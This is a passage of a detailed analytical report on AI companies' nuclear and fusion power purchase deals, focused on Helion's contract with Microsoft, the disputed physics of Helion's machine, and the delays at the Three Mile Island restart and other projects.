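# Helion Energy and the nuclear and fusion power deals of AI companies

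## What each contract commits the buyer and the seller to

Helion Energy is a company in Everett, Washington, that is trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion. In May 2023 it agreed to sell Microsoft power from a fusion plant it had not yet built and hoped to have running by 2028. No company had signed such a contract before. By the middle of 2025 four comparable agreements had followed. Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania from Constellation, which owns the largest fleet of nuclear plants in the United States. Google made separate deals with Kairos Power, a developer of small reactors, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a competitor of Helion. Amazon bought a stake in X-energy, which also designs small reactors, and agreed to support a first plant in Washington State.

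All three buyers operate many data centers used to train and run AI systems. Whether their deals are evidence about the growth of AI computing, or about energy as a limit on it, depends on what the parties promised each other, and the promises differ a good deal.

### How a company buys power from a plant

Data centers draw electricity day and night. Wind and solar farms, Microsoft's main sources of clean power when it signed with Helion, produce it only when the weather allows, as the technology news site GeekWire noted at the time. A company that buys as much renewable energy over a year as it uses can still draw carbon-emitting power in some hours. Google had matched its annual use this way for seven years by 2023, yet only about 64% of its data centers' supply that year was carbon-free when measured hour by hour, according to Power Magazine's *Google Bets Big on Nuclear*. Nuclear plants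 run through the night and the winter. Google's *New nuclear clean energy agreement with Kairos Power* gives this steady supply as one of two reasons for the deal, along with AI's need for new sources of electricity.

Every nuclear power station now running uses fission, which splits heavy atoms, usually uranium, and releases heat that the station uses to make steam and generate electricity. Fusion, the process that powers the sun, joins light atoms, such as forms of hydrogen. A fusion machine has to turn its fuel into a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their nuclei, and none has yet produced net electricity, meaning more than it consumes. A small modular reactor, or SMR, is a fission reactor of up to about 300 megawatts (MW) that its developer plans to build largely in a factory and install in groups.

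Megawatts (MW) measure the rate at which a plant produces energy, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the amount it produces. A plant running at 1,000 MW for a full year produces 8.76 TWh. The reactor at Three Mile Island ran at full capacity 96.3% of the time in its last year, according to Constellation (2024). If it did so again at its planned 835 MW, Microsoft would get about 7 TWh a year, compared with 0.44 TWh from a 50 MW fusion plant that never stopped.

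The usual contract is a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term agreement to buy a plant's electricity. The buyer normally pays only for the electricity the plant delivers. Developers often sign a PPA years before the plant is built, because they can show it to banks and investors as evidence of future income. Buyers may also acquire the plant's clean energy attributes, the right to count its carbon-free output as their own. The seller can sell these separately from the electricity.

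Attributes raise the question of additionality, or whether a deal adds generation that would not otherwise exist. In 2023 Constellation agreed to cover up to 35% of the power needs of a Microsoft data center in Boydton, Virginia, with nuclear attributes from reactors already on the grid. Reopening a closed reactor or building a new one does add supply, if the plant runs.

A plant under contract usually feeds the regional grid, where its output mixes with that of other plants, and the buyer's data center draws power from the grid at its own location. All the plants in the five deals are meant to work this way. This arrangement keeps the data center running when the plant stops for refueling, and it lets one plant serve several sites. Amazon instead arranged a direct connection at a Talen Energy nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The utilities AEP and Exelon objected that the connection would shift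 up to $140 million in transmission costs to other customers, Utility Dive reported.

### The terms of the five deals

| Deal | Size | Technology | Promised start | Form of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Helion, May 2023 | Target of 50 MW or more | Fusion | Online by 2028, then a one-year ramp-up | PPA, with penalties on Helion |
| Microsoft and Constellation, September 2024 | About 835 MW | Restarted fission reactor | 2028 | 20-year PPA |
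| Google and Kairos, October 2024 | Up to 500 MW | Salt-cooled SMRs | First by 2030, others through 2035 | Framework for later PPAs |
| Hermes 2 (first Kairos plant), August 2025 | Up to 50 MW of the 500 | Salt-cooled SMR | 2030 | PPA with a utility; attributes to Google |
| Amazon and X-energy, October 2024 | 320 MW at first; target above 5,000 MW by 2039 | Gas-cooled SMRs | Early 2030s | Equity, development funding, right to buy |
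| Google and Commonwealth, June 2025 | 200 MW | Fusion | Early 2030s | PPA, equity, option on later plants |

Helion (2023) announced that it expected the plant to be online by 2028 and would "target" 50 MW or more after a one-year ramp-up. Microsoft buys electricity once the plant generates it, and Constellation would market the power and manage its transmission. Helion has to start generating on a set schedule or pay penalties to both Microsoft and Constellation, as GeekWire reported in 2023.

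In the summer of 2026, Jackie Siebens, Helion's director of public affairs, described that duty more narrowly. She told a conference that under the contract the plant, now named Orion, must at minimum have a grid connection and "begin operations" by the end of 2028. She also said it would not reach 50 MW that year. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, treated both remarks as signs of a retreat. The 50 MW remark changes less than it seems to, because a plant that comes online during 2028 and needs a year to ramp up would reach full output in 2029 anyway.

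"Begin operations" is the more troubling phrase, because a machine could be wired to the grid and running tests without selling any electricity. GeekWire had described an obligation to generate electricity, and as late as the summer of 2025 Helion said it would supply Microsoft in 2028. Neuhauser could not establish whether the 2028 goal includes supplying electricity, and Microsoft declined to comment. The parties may have amended the contract, or Siebens may have paraphrased it loosely, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

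Microsoft's agreement with Constellation is far more conventional. The reactor, Three Mile Island Unit 1, ran until 2019, when Constellation shut it for economic reasons. (The 1979 accident happened in Unit 2, a separate reactor.) Microsoft will buy Unit 1's energy for 20 years to match the energy its data centers use in the territory of PJM, a grid operator covering 13 states. Constellation has renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center and planned to seek a license to at least 2054, about six years after Microsoft's term would end if the reactor restarts in 2028. Constellation (2025) restated the agreement's size and length in December 2025.

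Google's purchase from Commonwealth has the same basic form, except that the plant has not been built. The contract covers half the output of ARC, a 400 MW plant planned for Chesterfield County, Virginia. Google also put new money into the company, in which it first invested in 2021, and took an option on power from later plants, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google deal helps propel CFS fusion energy onto the grid*. The purchase takes effect only after Commonwealth has built ARC and connected it, as EnergyTech's *SPARC Flies* noted.

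Google and Kairos signed a Master Plant Development Agreement, under which Kairos would build and operate a series of reactors and sell Google the energy and attributes through separate PPAs. Power Magazine reported that Kairos would also have to meet agreed milestones, as Kairos had done under a $303 million federal award. Google's stated aim was an "orderbook" of several reactors, which could let the developer make each one cheaper than the last.

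In the first of the PPAs, in August 2025, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, agreed to buy up to 50 MW from Hermes 2, a Kairos Power reactor planned for Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Google does not buy the electricity but receives its clean energy attributes through TVA, whose grid already supplies Google's data centers in Tennessee and Alabama. Kairos raised the plant's planned output from 28 MW to 50 MW. The 2024 and 2025 statements include no plant for the remaining 450 of the 500 MW.

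Press coverage has overstated Amazon's arrangement more than any other. In October 2024, X-energy (2024) announced a financing round of about $500 million, anchored by Amazon and joined by four other investors, and said it aimed to bring more than 5,000 MW online by 2039. The first project is a plant of four 80 MW reactors in central Washington, with an option to expand to twelve. Amazon is paying for early development work and says that Energy Northwest, a consortium of public utilities, will build, own and operate the plant. At the time, Energy Intelligence's *Newbuild* described Amazon's PPA with Energy Northwest as "to-be-finalized". A year later, World Nuclear News' *Amazon updates SMR progress, with new images of proposed plant* still described a right to purchase power.

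Amazon "is not obligated to purchase" from X-energy, according to the prospectus X-energy published when it sold shares to the public in April 2026. This contradicts The Next Web's *Amazon-backed nuclear startup X-energy files for an IPO*, which described Amazon as "committing to purchase" as much as 5 gigawatts. Amazon holds options and first claim on manufacturing slots from 2031 to 2039, which it can pass to the utilities that would own the plants. It also has a right of first refusal on part of X-energy's other scheduled deliveries and a guarantee of the best terms that any outside customer gets. Customers, including Amazon, may delay, reduce or terminate their commitments. Five gigawatts would take more than 60 reactors, and the Washington project accounts for four of them.

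In these deals, technology companies have themselves signed power purchase agreements (PPAs) for a total of 1,085 MW, of which 835 MW is from a reactor that last ran in 2019.

### Who pays if a plant is late or never runs

If one of these plants fails, no data center loses power, because other generators on the grid make up the shortfall. The buyer loses a source of steady clean power and perhaps a favorable price, but most of the money at risk belongs to others.

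When the buyer pays only on delivery, the seller bears the risk that the plant won't work. Helion had raised $577 million by the time it signed with Microsoft, and its investors stand to lose their money if the machine fails. ARC will probably cost more than $2.5 billion, according to a local official cited in the Greater Richmond Partnership's *Google to buy power from Chesterfield fusion plant* (2025), and without a working plant Google owes Commonwealth nothing for electricity. Penalties shift more of the risk to the seller, but the buyer can collect only what the start-up is still able to pay. Once the plant runs, the buyer risks overpaying if the contract fixes the price and the market price then falls.

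Accounts differ on whether Microsoft is helping to fund the restart at Three Mile Island. Power Magazine wrote that Microsoft and Constellation had together committed $1.6 billion to it, but Constellation's announcement describes Microsoft only as a purchaser. If Microsoft is only a purchaser, Constellation bears any overruns in repair costs together with the federal government, which agreed in November 2025 to lend to the project (Constellation, 2025).

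Google and Amazon have already paid for their equity stakes, and they will lose that money if the developers fail. But the shares can rise before the developers deliver any electricity. X-energy sold about $1 billion of stock in April 2026, when it had not delivered a commercial reactor and no customer had made a final decision to build one. An investor in a reactor company can therefore profit from other people's expectations years before anyone learns whether the plant works, which makes an equity stake a weaker bet on delivered electricity than it may appear.

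Development funding pays for design, site studies and licensing. It is small compared with the cost of construction, and Amazon cannot recover it if Energy Northwest never builds. X-energy neither builds nor owns plants, and it says its customers bear nearly all of the cost of building them. In Washington the customer is Energy Northwest, a group of public utilities, so the utilities and their lenders would bear any overrun unless the eventual PPA moves it to Amazon. Amazon gets unusual compensation for its early support. Five years after the first Amazon-sponsored plant starts up, X-energy has to begin paying Amazon for cost savings achieved since, if later plants are cheaper than the prices in the first PPAs reflect.

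Under the Hermes 2 deal, TVA buys electricity from Kairos and supplies Google's data centers, which it has to serve from its other plants if the reactor is late. Don Moul, TVA's chief executive, said that Google was helping to carry "the cost and risk for first-of-a-kind nuclear projects" so that TVA's customers would not have to (quoted in Corio, 2025, *Our first advanced nuclear reactor project with Kairos Power*). How much Google carries is unknown, because the parties would not disclose the length of the contract, its full pricing or the division of risk, according to Power Magazine's *TVA Inks First U.S. Utility PPA for Gen IV Nuclear Power* (2025). TVA confirmed that it will pay market-based prices, fixed by time of day. If those are ordinary prices, the extra cost of a first reactor has to fall on Kairos, Google or public funds.

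### Whether a signature shows belief in the date

Microsoft probably thought Helion's machine was possible when it signed for 2028, though it may not have expected fusion power that year. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, told GeekWire that talks with Microsoft's data center group had begun five years before the signing and that the two companies had worked closely on technical checks.

But payment on delivery makes signing cheap, and a cheap act reveals little about belief. Suppose the plant has a probability *p* of delivering on time, that its power would then be worth *V* more to the buyer than the buyer pays for it, and that a late plant brings the buyer a penalty payment *D*. Signing costs the buyer *c* in lawyers, engineers and management time. The deal is worth signing whenever

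*pV* + (1 − *p*)*D* > *c*.

If *c* is a hundredth of *V* and there is no penalty, any probability above 1% is enough. If the penalty exceeds *c* and Helion can pay it, Microsoft gains even if the plant is certain to be late. The result would change if the buyer had other plans that depended on the date, such as a data center that could not open without the plant, but the five announcements describe no such plans.

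Microsoft can also do without Helion's power without changing its plans, because the contract is small. Microsoft already had contracts for more than 13,500 MW of clean power in 2023, so Helion's 50 MW added less than 0.4%. Wind and solar farms produce on average only a quarter to a third of their rated output, but even allowing for that, the Helion plant would supply less than 2% of the contracted energy.

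Missing a date can be expensive for the seller, which should make it more careful about what it promises. But the seller also benefits from signing the contract. Kirtley said the agreement put Helion in a stronger position with suppliers and commercial partners, and that having a customer is a key part of getting approval for a grid connection. Neuhauser thinks the company's bold claims also helped it raise $1.5 billion. A young company may reasonably accept a penalty in 2028 to raise capital in 2023.

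Money paid in advance is better evidence of a buyer's confidence than a PPA. Google's investment in Commonwealth and Amazon's in X-energy suggest that both buyers think the technology has a fair chance of working, but the investments are much weaker evidence that the buyers expect the plants to open on schedule. Commonwealth described the Google deal as a "demand signal" meant to start a commercial fusion market, and a company can send that signal while privately expecting the plant to be five years late.

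The missing numbers would settle much of this. A penalty of $100,000 and one of $100 million would both fit what is publicly known of Helion's contract, and only the larger would show that Microsoft had priced in the date. The public also doesn't know how late Helion can be before Microsoft may end the contract. The prices matter even more for judging whether energy limits AI. If Microsoft or Google had agreed to pay several times the market rate for steady power, that would be strong evidence that they expect to run short of it. A deal near the market rate, with nothing due until the plant runs, would be compatible with no shortage.

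## Helion's prototype results and the dispute over its physics

Microsoft owes Helion nothing until the plant delivers electricity, so the deal's value depends on whether Helion's machine works. Most fusion companies plan to boil water with the heat of fusion and drive a turbine with the steam. Helion wants to draw current directly from the plasma, which is the main reason it thinks it can reach the grid before its competitors. Several physicists doubt that this approach can work.

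### One pulse of the machine

Polaris, Helion's seventh and last prototype, is a 19-meter tube surrounded by magnetic coils. Capacitors, which store electric charge and can release it very quickly, power the coils. The capacitors hold at least 50 megajoules (MJ), according to Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity*. That is about 14 kilowatt-hours, or half a day's electricity for an average American home.

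Each pulse begins at both ends of the tube. Coils at each end turn a puff of gas into plasma and shape it into a field-reversed configuration (FRC), a ring of plasma held together largely by its own magnetic field. More coils fire the two rings at each other at up to 1.6 million kilometers per hour, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. The rings collide and merge in the middle, which turns their motion into heat. Nearly all of the heat goes to the ions (the bare nuclei) rather than the electrons.

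The central coils then strengthen their field, to more than 15 tesla in Polaris, at least five times the field of a typical hospital MRI scanner. This squeezes the merged ring until nuclei fuse. Fusion releases fast charged particles that raise the pressure, so the ring expands against the field. This expansion drives a current in the coils that recharges the capacitors. Kirtley writes in *A note on FRC instabilities* that the plasma lasts less than a millisecond.

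An FRC suits this scheme because its pressure almost equals the pressure of the magnetic field outside it, so the plasma can push back hard on the coils. The ratio of the two pressures, called beta, is close to 100% in an FRC. By Helion's account, it averages 5% or less in a tokamak, the doughnut-shaped machine that Commonwealth is building.

### How recovery lowers the fusion needed

Most of the energy in a Helion pulse goes into magnetic fields rather than the plasma. Votroubek's *More on Helion's pulsed approach to fusion* puts the share at up to 90%. When the fields relax, this energy flows back to the capacitors, minus some loss to electrical resistance. That would happen even without fusion, so fusion only has to replace the energy each pulse loses.

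Let *E* be the energy put into a pulse, *r* the share of it that the machine recovers, *Y* the energy released by fusion and *c* the share of that energy converted to electricity. The machine comes out ahead when

*Y* > (1 − *r*)*E* / *c*.

The table shows the results for *E* = 50 MJ. The middle column uses *c* = 0.85, since Helion's models suggest it can convert more than 85% of the plasma's energy. The last column is for deuterium-tritium fuel, for which *c* is much lower. All the figures are illustrative and exclude the power for pumps, cooling, controls and fuel processing.

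| Share of input recovered | Fusion needed, *c* = 0.85 | Fusion needed with deuterium-tritium, *c* = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.9 MJ | 14.7 MJ |
| 90% | 5.9 MJ | 29.4 MJ |
| 85% | 8.8 MJ | 44.1 MJ |

Recovering ten percentage points less of the energy triples the amount of fusion required. Troy Carter, who directs the fusion division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that direct recovery would be a real advantage for Helion if the company can do it. Fusion Energy Base's *Fusion physics part 1* explains that any fusion plant with efficient enough conversion can produce a surplus, even if fusion releases less energy than it took to heat the plasma.

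Kirtley's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* claims this for Helion, assuming 95% recovery. The claim is sensitive to that number. If 90% of a 50 MJ pulse is in the magnetic fields, about 5 MJ is left to heat the plasma. At 95% recovery, the machine needs only 2.9 MJ of fusion energy. Below about 91.5%, it needs more than 5 MJ and is no longer exempt from breakeven.

So it matters that the 95% figure is a projection. *Measuring electricity production from fusion* (Singh, 2025) gives the efficiency of Helion's circuits only as "above 90%". Helion also has to check whether losses grow when there is plasma in the machine.

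### The choice of fuel

Deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, fuse more easily than any other practical fuel. But about four-fifths of the energy leaves in neutrons, which have no charge and so cannot push on a magnetic field. Other companies can capture that energy as heat, but Helion has no steam cycle and would lose it, which is why the table's last column is so much worse.

Helion's long-term plan is to fuse deuterium with helium-3, a light form of helium, because that reaction puts most of its energy into charged particles. But the reaction is much slower than deuterium-tritium fusion. Kirtley and Milroy (2023), in *Fundamental Scaling of Adiabatic Compression of Field Reversed Configuration Thermonuclear Fusion Plasmas*, estimate that it has one-twentieth the power density under the same conditions. They argue that high beta makes up for this. In their model, fusion power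 per unit of volume rises with the square of beta and the fourth power of the magnetic field, so raising beta from 0.1 to 1 multiplies it by 100.

Helium-3 is also very scarce. Helion plans to make it by fusing deuterium with itself, which yields helium-3 directly in some reactions and tritium in others. Tritium decays into helium-3, but slowly, with a half-life of 12.3 years. In Kirtley and Milroy's own model, deuterium alone does not break even, so making helium-3 this way would add little or nothing to the plant's output.

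Orion will use some tritium at first. Helion expects to use a mix of fuels and to cut the tritium as its machines qualify for higher temperatures, according to its *Frequently asked questions* (updated in May 2026). If Orion starts with a lot of tritium in 2028, its first pulses will need yields closer to those in the table's last column than to those in the middle one.

### What Polaris has and has not shown

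Helion (2026) announced in February that Polaris had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees Celsius, both firsts for a privately developed machine. The previous prototype, Trenta, had reached 100 million. Government laboratories had fused the same fuel long before, so the results marked progress for Helion rather than for fusion in general.

The evidence for fusion looks solid. *How we conducted and measured D-T fusion* (Hua, 2026) describes several independent detectors. Diamond sensors detected neutrons at 14.1 million electronvolts, an energy characteristic of deuterium-tritium fusion, and a plastic plate recorded tracks of the helium nuclei that the reaction also produces. Ryan McBride, a plasma physicist who has worked at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed diagnostic data and endorsed both results, though in a comment Helion chose for its press release.

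Hua did not give Polaris's total fusion yield in joules, so nobody outside the company can place the machine in the table above. He reported a neutron signal about ten times that of comparable pulses with deuterium alone, but much of that increase comes from switching to a fuel that fuses more easily. He also wrote that Helion still had to increase fusion "by orders of magnitude".

Polaris has not demonstrated net electricity in any published result. Helion said in 2021 that Polaris could do so as soon as 2024, but the machine only began operating at the end of that year. Helion has since dropped the term "net electricity" and now wants Polaris to "demonstrate electricity from fusion", which means showing that some of the energy returning to the capacitors came from fusion. A machine could pass that test while consuming far more electricity than it produced. Helion says "net electricity"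 was poorly defined and caused confusion. Companies do draw the boundary of the measurement differently, but Helion could have specified its own boundary and kept the goal.

Even the easier test requires careful measurement. Singh's team measures the capacitors' voltage to better than 99% accuracy. Stored energy depends on the square of voltage, so a 1% voltage error would shift the measured energy of a 50 MJ bank by about 1 MJ, enough to hide a small contribution from fusion. Helion may avoid this problem by measuring one section of the bank at a time, or the errors before and after the pulse may cancel out.

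A power plant also has to pulse repeatedly. Trenta completed 10,000 high-power pulses in two years. If Orion pulsed ten times a second, it would pass that total in 17 minutes. To deliver 50 MW at that rate, it would need a surplus of 5 MJ from every pulse, which would require about 8.8 MJ of fusion energy even with 95% recovery and *c* = 0.85.

In May 2026 GeekWire reported that Helion was building a machine called Tiny Merge, about 8 feet long and less than an eighth the size of Polaris. A small machine needs less energy and lets engineers try new ideas faster. Helion planned to have Tiny Merge running by the end of the summer and to use it first to study how plasma rings form and merge. Manav Singh, Helion's director of electrical engineering, said the company had studied this on earlier prototypes but that new results had raised further questions.

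Building a cheap test machine is sensible engineering, but the timing is awkward. Forming and merging the rings are the first steps of the pulse, and Helion was still investigating them about a year after it began work on Orion's site. By GeekWire's count, Helion had roughly two years left to apply the lessons to the plant's final design.

### What the critics say

John Slough, whose University of Washington research helped give rise to Helion, has since split with the company. He thinks the problem is in this same stage. The magnetic field trapped inside an FRC, called its flux, keeps heat in by separating the plasma from its surroundings. Slough told Scientific American that smashing rings together at such speed and then compressing them causes instabilities, and that the ring suffers a "catastrophic" loss of flux before enough fusion can occur. He also sees no physical way for Helion's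 design to achieve helium-3 fusion.

Kirtley replied that Slough relies on dated one-dimensional models and ignores how fast the pulse is. He does not deny that FRCs are unstable. They can tip over inside the external field, or spin until they distort and break up. Helion makes the rings long and thin to counter tipping, and aims to finish the pulse before the distortion from spinning grows.

The temperatures in Polaris are some evidence for Kirtley's view, since a ring that fell apart at once could hardly reach 150 million degrees. But temperature doesn't show how much flux survived or for how long. After the deuterium-tritium tests, Hua listed "larger and more stable FRCs" among the remaining work. *Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression* (2025), which models the same process, likewise describes Trenta's fusion performance as needing improvement before the technology can be a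 viable power source.

In the *Journal of Fusion Energy* in February 2026, Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and his group challenged a different assumption, Kirtley and Milroy's premise that ions can stay much hotter than electrons. Only the ions fuse, while hot electrons lose energy as radiation and take up part of the pressure that the magnetic field can hold. In Kirtley and Milroy's equations, ions ten times as hot as the electrons produce about 3.3 times as much fusion power as they would at equal temperatures in the same field. The premise also lowers the minimum temperature for an energy gain with helium-3 from 20 to 10 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or from about 230 million to 115 million degrees.

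Polaris, at about 13 keV, falls between those two thresholds. By Helion's own model, a helium-3 plasma that hot could show a gain only if the ions stay hotter than the electrons. Lackner's group argues that ordinary collisions pass heat from ions to electrons and make the requirements "much more demanding" than Helion's analysis suggests.

Helion answers that the temperatures even out only after the pulse is over. Kirtley and Milroy estimate that equalizing takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds, which makes this a reasonable defense for a pulse well under a millisecond.

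An objection from Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, makes this claim harder to defend. In *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (2026), Nicolas calculated that a deuterium-helium-3 reactor of this type must confine its plasma for more than 10 milliseconds if the peak field is below 25 tesla. Helion says it needs confinement of hundreds of microseconds to milliseconds. If Nicolas is right, the plasma must last long enough for the ions to lose much of their advantage, at least toward the short end of Kirtley and Milroy's range.

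Longer confinement would probably take a bigger plasma. In Kirtley and Milroy's formula, confinement time grows slightly faster than the square of the ring's radius, so a tenfold increase takes about three times the radius if density and shape stay the same. Helion acknowledges that larger rings with more trapped flux are more prone to instability, which is relevant to Slough's complaint. The other option is a stronger magnet. Going from 15 to 25 tesla would multiply fusion power per unit of volume nearly eightfold at the same temperature and beta, but the coils would have to survive much greater forces on every pulse.

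Nicolas also stresses that most of the magnetic energy fills empty space around the plasma and doesn't heat it. Votroubek presents this as a strength because that energy is recovered. Both can be right, because a large circulating flow of energy is harmless if 98% of it is recovered but makes the machine unworkable at 80%. On the web page that links to Nicolas's paper, Helion replies by repeating the projection that modern electronics should recover more than 95%, well above estimates from older experiments.

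Nicolas told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he admitted he is on the pessimistic side about fusion companies. His calculation assumes standard thermonuclear reaction rates, but Kirtley and Milroy say their plasmas contain extra fast ions that fuse more often. If so, the plasma would need to be confined for less time.

Helion could answer much of this by publishing Polaris's fusion yield, its confinement time at full compression, and the energy it recovers with plasma in the machine. The company says some data must stay proprietary, and Carter told Scientific American that its reluctance to publish makes its direction hard to assess. Helion may have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but its critics have published their calculations in a journal, while its replies rest largely on models and data that outsiders can't check. On that evidence,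 Polaris could plausibly produce some electricity from fusion, but a Helion plant is unlikely to be selling net electricity in 2028.

### How the 2028 date has changed

Helion's public wording has become more cautious since construction began. In July 2025 the company still said it was on track for 2028 (Helion, 2025). Neuhauser found that during 2026 it removed from its website a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. In *The world's first fusion power plant*, Helion now promises "initial operations beginning in 2028" without defining them, and it uses the same phrase to summarize its 2023 agreement with Microsoft.

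Helion has softened its promise about output less. In December 2025 the site said that Orion "will produce" at least 50 MW after a ramp-up, and by May 2026 it said that Orion "is expected to provide" that much. Neuhauser reported that a Helion executive acknowledged in the summer of 2026 that full power would not come before 2029 or 2030. However, the one-year ramp-up in the original plan already implied full power in 2029.

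In June 2026 the Washington Department of Health granted Orion licenses for radioactive materials and radioactive air emissions, which Helion (2026) called the first such licenses for any fusion power plant. They cover the safety of the site, its staff and its procedures, not whether the machine will generate electricity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 2023 to treat fusion machines much like particle accelerators, which leaves most of the licensing to states such as Washington. Permits are not holding Orion back, and Helion began constructing the generator building in 2026.

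### Money and ties to OpenAI

Investors have grown more optimistic while Helion's schedule has loosened. In June 2026, Helion raised $465 million in a round led by Thrive Capital (Helion, 2026) that valued the company at $15.5 billion, nearly three times its January 2025 valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round*). Helion added $35 million in September, a week after Neuhauser's report on the schedule (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

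Orion alone can't justify Helion's $15.5 billion valuation. If it sold 50 MW around the clock at $100 per megawatt-hour, it would take in about $44 million a year, and the valuation is some 350 times that. Investors are paying for a small chance that later plants will become a very large business. They could think Helion will probably fail and still find the shares worth buying, so the valuation is weak evidence about whether Orion will deliver power in 2028.

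Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, ran the start-up program Y Combinator when Kirtley and a colleague took their idea there, and he later backed Helion. By June 2026 he had left Helion's board, as OpenAI and Helion explored a partnership. Some coverage, including Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (2026), still wrongly described him as chair.

Altman has left Helion's board and so would not represent it in any negotiation, but if he has kept his stake, he would still gain from a deal that raised the company's value. A contract between OpenAI and Helion would therefore be weaker evidence of demand for fusion power than Microsoft's contract.

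## What the other projects have built, licensed and delayed

Other developers besides Helion are running late. Kairos, X-energy and Commonwealth must each build a first machine before the plant that Google or Amazon is backing, and all three first machines are delayed by at least two years. None of the companies has changed the date for its later plant. The only project ahead of schedule is the restart at Three Mile Island, which needs no new technology.

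| Project | First target | Latest target | Main steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane restart (Microsoft) | 2028 | Second half of 2027 | Approval to operate, fuel loading |
| Hermes, Kairos's test reactor | 2026 | 2028 | Construction, operating license |
| Hermes 2 (Google) | 2030 | 2030 | Construction, operating license |
| First Xe-100 plant, in Texas | About 2027 | Early 2030s | Decision to build, construction, operating license |
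| Cascade, in Washington State (Amazon) | Early 2030s | Early 2030s | Construction permit and everything after it |
| SPARC, Commonwealth's test machine | 2025 | 2027 | Assembly, first plasma |
| ARC (Google) | Early 2030s | Early 2030s | Results from SPARC, licensing, construction |

### Reopening Three Mile Island Unit 1

Three Mile Island Unit 1 closed in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap natural gas, although its license ran until 2034. Constellation is spending $1.6 billion to reopen it as the Crane Clean Energy Center, with help from a $1 billion federal loan. Constellation's *Request for Prospective, Limited Waiver*, filed in March 2026, describes the $1.6 billion as the company's own investment, which is consistent with the view that Microsoft is only purchasing the plant's power.

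Much of the work is repair, such as fixing a partly dismantled cooling tower and restoring the controls. Constellation ordered three building-sized transformers from South Korea and reinforced the bridge to the island to bear their weight, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TMI owner says Pa. nuclear plant is on track to reopen*. By June 2026 the plant had more than 550 permanent staff on site, including 80 trainee operators. About 145 of them had worked there before it shut, an advantage that would have shrunk the longer it stayed closed.

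The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its environmental review of the Crane restart in September 2026. Constellation still needed the NRC to approve an exemption and three license amendments, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). These approvals would let the reactor run only until April 2034, less than seven years into Microsoft's 20-year purchase. The remaining years depend on a license extension that Constellation has not yet received.

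The Associated Press reported in *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) that no commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began decommissioning it. Hardly anyone had tried, so this is weak evidence against restarts. The American attempt furthest along is at Palisades in Michigan, where the owner, Holtec, began loading fuel in August 2026 and paused after a fuel assembly tilted out of position. Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press that a restart involves a lot to track but is relatively straightforward. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks owners could restore these plants if they spent enough on safety, but says they are not doing so.

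### How the grid connection became the obstacle

A reactor that is ready to run still needs a grid connection. PJM, the regional grid operator, models how each new plant would affect its network to see which lines would overload. Constellation applied for a faster review meant for projects that were nearly ready, and in May 2025 PJM accepted Crane along with 50 others. Constellation then moved its target date from 2028 to 2027.

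The first phase of PJM's study disrupted this plan by making Crane's full connection depend on transmission projects that PJM had already approved for other reasons. They include hundreds of miles of new high-voltage lines, some as far away as West Virginia, and the last project may not enter service until December 2030. Constellation neither builds nor pays for these lines, so it could not speed them up. Until all of them were finished, PJM would decide year by year how much of Crane's output the grid could take, so a reactor ready in 2027 might have spent three years partly idle.

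Constellation found a solution at Eddystone, near Philadelphia, where it owns two 380 MW oil and gas units. It had arranged to retire them on May 31, 2025, but the day before, the US energy secretary ordered it to keep them available for emergencies. The order also barred the units from counting as dependable capacity. Eddystone therefore had no use for its 760 MW of capacity interconnection rights, which entitle a plant to have its output counted and delivered as dependable capacity.

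The two plants are about 100 miles apart, but power from either one loads many of the same lines further along. PJM's model already reserved capacity for Eddystone. If Crane takes over that capacity, PJM no longer treats Crane as the cause of some of the overloads, so Crane doesn't have to wait for the lines that would fix them. Constellation also considered giving up the rights at Eddystone, but found that the benefit would spread too thinly across the grid to help Crane.

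PJM's rules did not let an applicant change the source of its rights at that stage, and a new application would have delayed Crane's connection agreement until at least 2028. Constellation asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, to waive the rules, and FERC agreed in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026) reported that Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, said in August that this decision and an NRC approval concerning fuel had cleared the way for a restart in the second half of 2027.

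The waiver probably removes most of the delay, but perhaps not all. The right to deliver one megawatt at Eddystone may translate to less than one megawatt at Crane, and Constellation claimed only that the transfer would resolve "a significant number" of the overloads. Few other plants could copy the remedy, because Constellation happened to own idle rights in a useful part of the grid. It told FERC that these circumstances were "highly unlikely to recur". Such waivers can't be very rare, though, because the same filing cites three similar ones, including one for the restart of the Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa.

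### Kairos and the salt-cooled reactor

Kairos combines solid fuel with a liquid coolant that no power company has used. The fuel is uranium particles the size of poppy seeds, each coated in carbon and ceramic to trap radioactive products. Each graphite ball, or pebble, holds thousands of these particles and floats in molten fluoride salt. The salt carries away the pebbles' heat to make steam.

Most conventional reactors keep their water liquid by holding it at about 150 times normal air pressure. Fluoride salt stays liquid at far higher temperatures with almost no added pressure, so Kairos can use a thinner vessel and produce hotter steam. However, the salt corrodes metal when hot and freezes at about 460 degrees Celsius.

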